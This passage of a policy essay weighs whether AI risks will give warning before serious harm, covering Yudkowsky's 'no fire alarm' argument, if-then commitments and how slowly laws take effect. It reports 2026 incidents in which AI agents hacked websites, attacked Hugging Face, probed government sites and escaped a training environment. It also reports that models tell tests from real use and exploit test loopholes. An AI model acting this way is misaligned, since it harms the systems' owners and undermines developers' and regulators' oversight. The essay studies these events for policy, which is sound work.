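Gradual mitigation works only if evidence of a danger appears before the serious harm, and institutions then respond faster than the danger grows. Suppose the first clear sign appears 24 months before the harm. If officials take 3 months to learn of it, 12 to agree on a law and 18 to put the law into force, the law takes effect nine months after the harm. Nobody can know in advance how long the warning will be, but the events of 2026 give some idea of how long the three steps take.

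### Why Yudkowsky expects no fire alarm

In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. When three students sat together without actors, five of the eight groups never reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Each student in a group looked to the others and saw people who seemed calm.

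Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), used the experiment to explain what a fire alarm does. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicted that there would be no such alarm for AGI. There might be signs that it was close, but experts would dispute every one until someone had built it.

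Yudkowsky's historical examples are people who were close to a breakthrough and didn't know it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thinks people say "fifty years" when they can't see how to do something, and that this feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two. Most AI experts are in a worse position than Wright or Fermi, because they don't work at the leading project and the date depends on what the people there know.

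Yudkowsky also described a conference panel on which most of the researchers agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that AI certainly couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them hesitantly suggested a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them, and a score of 80–90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. Within months, a new method had raised the best score from 50–60% to about 70%. Language models reached about 90% in late 2019, so the second prediction probably held, but not by much. Yudkowsky concluded that people who struggle to say what will be impossible in two years shouldn't be confident about ten.

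One reader compared waiting for AGI to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 just before the 1 comes up. If AGI depends on a single insight that could come at any time, people will have no more warning than the person rolling the die. But if it depends on steady improvement, as METR's trend suggests, they should see it getting closer.

Yudkowsky's examples show that experts can be badly surprised, but he doesn't count how often this happens. Experts have also expected technologies too early, as when Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener expected human hibernation by 2000. The nuclear example also gives some reason for hope, because the physicists who warned President Roosevelt in 1939 didn't need Fermi and the other doubters to agree first.

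### What has happened since 2017

In 2017, Yudkowsky listed three signs that leading scientists had said would convince them AGI was near. The signs were seeing how to build it with existing tools, no longer finding their work difficult, and talking with an AI that seemed truly smart. Years later, a reader pointed out that ChatGPT already seemed smart in conversation and asked whether that made it AGI.

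AI has also passed many of the tests that people once proposed as signs that AGI was close. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, making art and driving cars, and notes that none of them led to wide agreement that it was. A gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 didn't either. Experts' forecasts of when AGI will arrive still differ by decades, as Yudkowsky predicted.

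He was less accurate about what people would do without agreement. He thought a society that ignored early signs would probably ignore later ones, and that people who put off acting tend to put it off again the next year. But by September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown, as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

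*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes a fire alarm, such as a milestone that everyone takes to mean AGI is near, from a warning shot, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. Gradual mitigation needs only warning shots, because a legislature can require companies to secure their test systems after such an attempt without deciding whether AGI will arrive in 2029 or 2060. Yudkowsky's essay is therefore a strong objection to waiting for experts to agree on a date, but a weaker one to a policy that responds to particular failures.

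### Would weaker systems fail first?

People who expect warning shots reason that AI improves in steps and that companies run each model a vast number of times, so a dangerous tendency should show up before any model is skilled enough to hide it or do great damage. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft introduced Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that it was only a web app and couldn't directly harm anyone. Gradual mitigation relies on warnings like this one, which come without serious damage.

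But Microsoft fixed the behaviour and never published a report on its causes, so other developers learned little from it. A company that corrects each visible failure may remove the warnings without fixing their cause.

Casper and colleagues add that a good record can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine flights before it was destroyed during launch in 1986, and those successes made it easier to neglect safety warnings. Engineers had seen damaged seals after earlier shuttle flights and advised against the launch in time to stop it, but managers overruled them.

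Warnings from tests may also become less reliable as models improve. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after a company releases the model. If weaker models fail openly and stronger ones behave well only during tests, fewer observed failures could mean either that AI is getting safer or that testers are missing more.

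### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, to which more than 100 experts contributed, summarises research for governments without recommending policies. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

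The EU's AI Act illustrates how a law can be too late for one danger and too early for another. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*, the Act took over three years to pass while AI kept advancing. The centre also worries that the EU may have acted prematurely, because the law will be difficult to amend if AI develops in a different direction.

The dilemma is much harder for a licensing system than for a duty to report accidents, because the reports are themselves evidence.

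### How much evidence a government should demand

Supporters of evidence-based AI policy want strong evidence before governments adopt rules that are costly or hard to reverse. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado wanted governments to keep their existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of other computer systems. Seventeen researchers, including Arvind Narayanan, argued that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before committing to strict measures against it.

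Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. Testing whether a model insults people is much easier than measuring its effects on society, and harms that have never happened leave no data. Much of the research also depends on companies that regulation would affect. Casper's group points out that five of the seventeen researchers had ties to for-profit companies that the researchers' article didn't list.

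They compare the demand for more proof with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which delayed regulation for years by emphasising doubt. The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay. But by the mid-1960s scientists already had strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, and the tobacco companies were disputing existing data. No such data exist on AI escaping human control, so the history of tobacco can't show that this danger is real.

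The most useful part of Casper and colleagues' argument is their distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation limits how they do it, for example by requiring documentation, much as food companies must print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because these produce the missing knowledge.

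They list 15 measures of this kind, including the following:

- Developers register their most advanced models and report how much computing power they use.
- Independent experts assess the risks of each of these models.
- Developers document how they would shut a model down.
- Developers report serious incidents promptly.
- Governments protect whistleblowers.

In February 2025 they judged that the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15, and that Britain and the United States had fully adopted one each. They also say voluntary disclosure isn't enough, because lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products in case opponents use the documents in court. Unless the law requires records, a careful company that keeps them may be worse off than one that doesn't.

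The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency duties and incident reports, and other supporters of evidence-based policy now want governments to produce evidence as well as wait for it. Opponents of process rules worry that governments will use the information they collect to justify stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues answer that voters and officials would still have to find the evidence convincing. The main remaining dispute is over what to do if the reports are alarming but inconclusive.

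### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly acted outside the companies' instructions or limits. The dates show how long the public took to find out.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents took over a German website for programmers | Spring | September |
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests | From April | 30 July |
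| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July |
| OpenAI's agents acted unexpectedly on US government websites | Summer | 25 September |
| An OpenAI model got out of its restricted training environment | 20 September | Within a week |

The date for the German website comes from CNews' *Создан «стоп-кран» для ChatGPT на случай его выхода из-под контроля* (2026), a Russian news report, and the dates for Anthropic come from Anadolu Agency. Hugging Face itself disclosed the July attack. OpenAI concluded on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably carried it out, and disclosed this on 22 July, according to CNews. The September date comes from TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

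The companies responded within hours in some cases and weeks in others. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 25 September, a few hours after disclosing the incidents on government websites, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. It resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

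Governments did less. President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reports.

These systems failed before they could do catastrophic damage, which is encouraging for gradual mitigation. The incidents on government websites, for example, don't appear to have exposed any private information. The evidence came in time in these cases, and the companies changed their practices in response.

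The delays are less encouraging. The public learned of the July attack within days because the victim announced it, but news of some other incidents took months to come out. The three months that the imaginary officials at the start of this section needed to learn of the first sign therefore looks realistic. The table includes only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed. A law requiring companies to report incidents within days would shorten some of these delays, but not the time a company takes to notice what its agents have done.

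By November, OpenAI had introduced Control Room, a system that can stop a model's task within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. TechSpot had reported that an earlier kill switch failed in September. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks all the models' requests until someone repairs it. But the 35 seconds cover only the last step of a response, after a monitor, which is itself an AI model, has noticed a problem and sent the order to stop.

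### How long laws take

Laws take far longer to work than a company's decision to pause.

| Law | Signed or in force | When the duties apply | Wait | Growth in task horizon if it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | 12 months | 8-fold |
| EU high-risk duties, first group | July 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months | 16-fold |
| Illinois SB 315, audits | July 2026 | 2028 | 18 months | 22-fold |
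| EU high-risk duties, second group | July 2026 | August 2028 | 24 months | 64-fold |

The EU's high-risk duties cover AI in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices. They were originally due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment to the AI Act that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them. The waits in the table exclude the time legislators spent writing and debating the law.

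The last column uses the doubling time of roughly four months that Anthropic gave in *When AI builds itself* (2026). At that rate, a horizon of 16 hours would double 4.5 times in the 18 months between the signing of the Illinois law and its first audits. It would grow by a factor of a little over 22, to about 360 hours, or nine working weeks. With METR's slower doubling time of 196 days, it would grow about 7-fold, and with the faster one of 89 days, about 71-fold.

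This comparison makes laws look slower than they are. A model that can do nine weeks of programming is not 22 times as dangerous as one that can do two days, because harm still requires someone to misuse it or lose control of it, and defenders can use the same model to repair their software. Companies also start preparing before a law takes effect. Auditors in 2028 will examine the models of 2028, so the law won't become useless just because AI has improved. Some powers are already in force, including the European Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act, which began on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

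In another way, the comparison is too favourable to the laws, because it assumes that legislators addressed the right danger. Most of the 2026 incidents happened while companies were training or testing their models, whereas the EU's high-risk duties mainly cover how organisations use AI. A legislature responding to the incidents would have to start again with a new bill or hope that its existing rules were broad enough.

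### Agreeing on the response before the evidence arrives

Supporters of gradual mitigation can answer much of this by proposing that governments and companies decide now what they will do if a particular danger appears. In the opening example, the imaginary officials took 33 months to respond, including 12 months to agree on a law. If they had agreed on it in advance, they would have needed only 21 months and finished three months before the harm.

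Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, explained such plans in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). They take the form "if an AI model has capability X, protections Y must be in place", and a developer delays the model if the protections aren't ready. People can support these plans without agreeing on a timeline, because those who think the capability is imminent can expect protections soon, while those who think it will never appear can expect to pay for little more than the tests.

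Karnofsky's main example is a model that could advise a novice on making a chemical or biological weapon. He shows how much a usable trigger has to specify:

- The capability. His version concerns someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The trigger is reached if the model gives this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%.
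- The test. A realistic experiment would be dangerous, so testers use substitutes, from harmless laboratory tasks to written questions. They have to try hard to get the model's best performance, and check that it hasn't simply memorised the answers.
- The protections. In his example, even a determined user must reliably fail to get the advice, and terrorists must be very unlikely to be able to steal the model.
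- The safety buffer. Developers act when tests suggest that the capability is near, without waiting until it is clearly present.
- The checks. Outside auditors confirm that the company ran the tests properly and kept its promise.

The buffer has to last as long as the protections take to build. If the task horizon doubles every four months and a protection takes a year to build, the trigger has to be at one-eighth of the dangerous level. For example, if a horizon of 400 hours would be dangerous, the company should start work when its model reaches 50 hours. If progress accelerated to a doubling every two months, the same buffer would last only six months. And because METR can't yet reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, nobody could be sure when a model had reached 50 hours.

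Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework of this general kind in 2025. The approach seems to have worked in one case they describe. Several companies released models with extra safeguards that year because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies acted before they had proof of danger, as a buffer is supposed to ensure.

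*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six capabilities that might deserve triggers. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) argues that companies should publish early versions of their safeguards and improve them through use, as they do with products. Karnofsky also cautions that if extremely dangerous capabilities arrive within a few years, nobody should assume that companies' commitments will be good enough to contain them. They also suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

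### How triggers fail

First, a trigger can fail because people reach it and carry on. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, considers a rule that someone might have written in 2020, requiring a pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since shown such behaviour, and development has continued. The rule might have been badly designed, because a model that deceives a tester in an artificial experiment is not yet a catastrophe. But people can make the same excuse about almost any trigger once stopping has become expensive. A trigger is harder to explain away if it names the test and the required response in advance.

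Companies may also judge for themselves whether they have met the condition. As Karnofsky described OpenAI's framework in 2024, the company could continue developing a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was below "critical". In September 2026, OpenAI classified its new model Astra as having reached the critical level for cyberattacks and released a version that refuses advanced cyberattack requests. This didn't necessarily break the 2024 rule, since the safeguards may have reduced the risk enough, and OpenAI has revised its framework since 2024. But how much a rule like this restrains a company depends on the company's own estimate of how well its safeguards work.

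A company can also withdraw the promise. Anthropic had committed to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic had a serious reason, since a careful company that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. Karnofsky had suggested that early commitments include an escape clause for this situation. But leading AI companies are usually close to each other, so a clause that applies whenever a rival is close may excuse a company from pausing in most situations where the pledge would matter.

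### The pauses companies made anyway

Within months of that change, both companies had paused some of their work. This is evidence that companies can slow down despite competition. It also suggests that a visible accident can lead a company to stop even when no written promise requires it to.

However, the pauses were short and partial. OpenAI's August pause covered only some of its training, and the company presented Astra in early September. Its September pause lasted about six days. Rivals had little time to overtake OpenAI, so the pauses are weak evidence of whether a company would stop for a year. The companies were also responding to incidents that had already happened, whereas an if-then commitment is supposed to take effect earlier, when tests show that a model could cause an incident.

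OpenAI itself decided when to pause and when to resume. Condon reports that it promised to resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as AI develops. Karnofsky thought voluntary commitments would never be enough against large commercial opportunities, and that governments should eventually turn the ones that worked into law. Under such a law, a regulator or an independent auditor would have had to decide whether the safeguards OpenAI added by 1 October were good enough.
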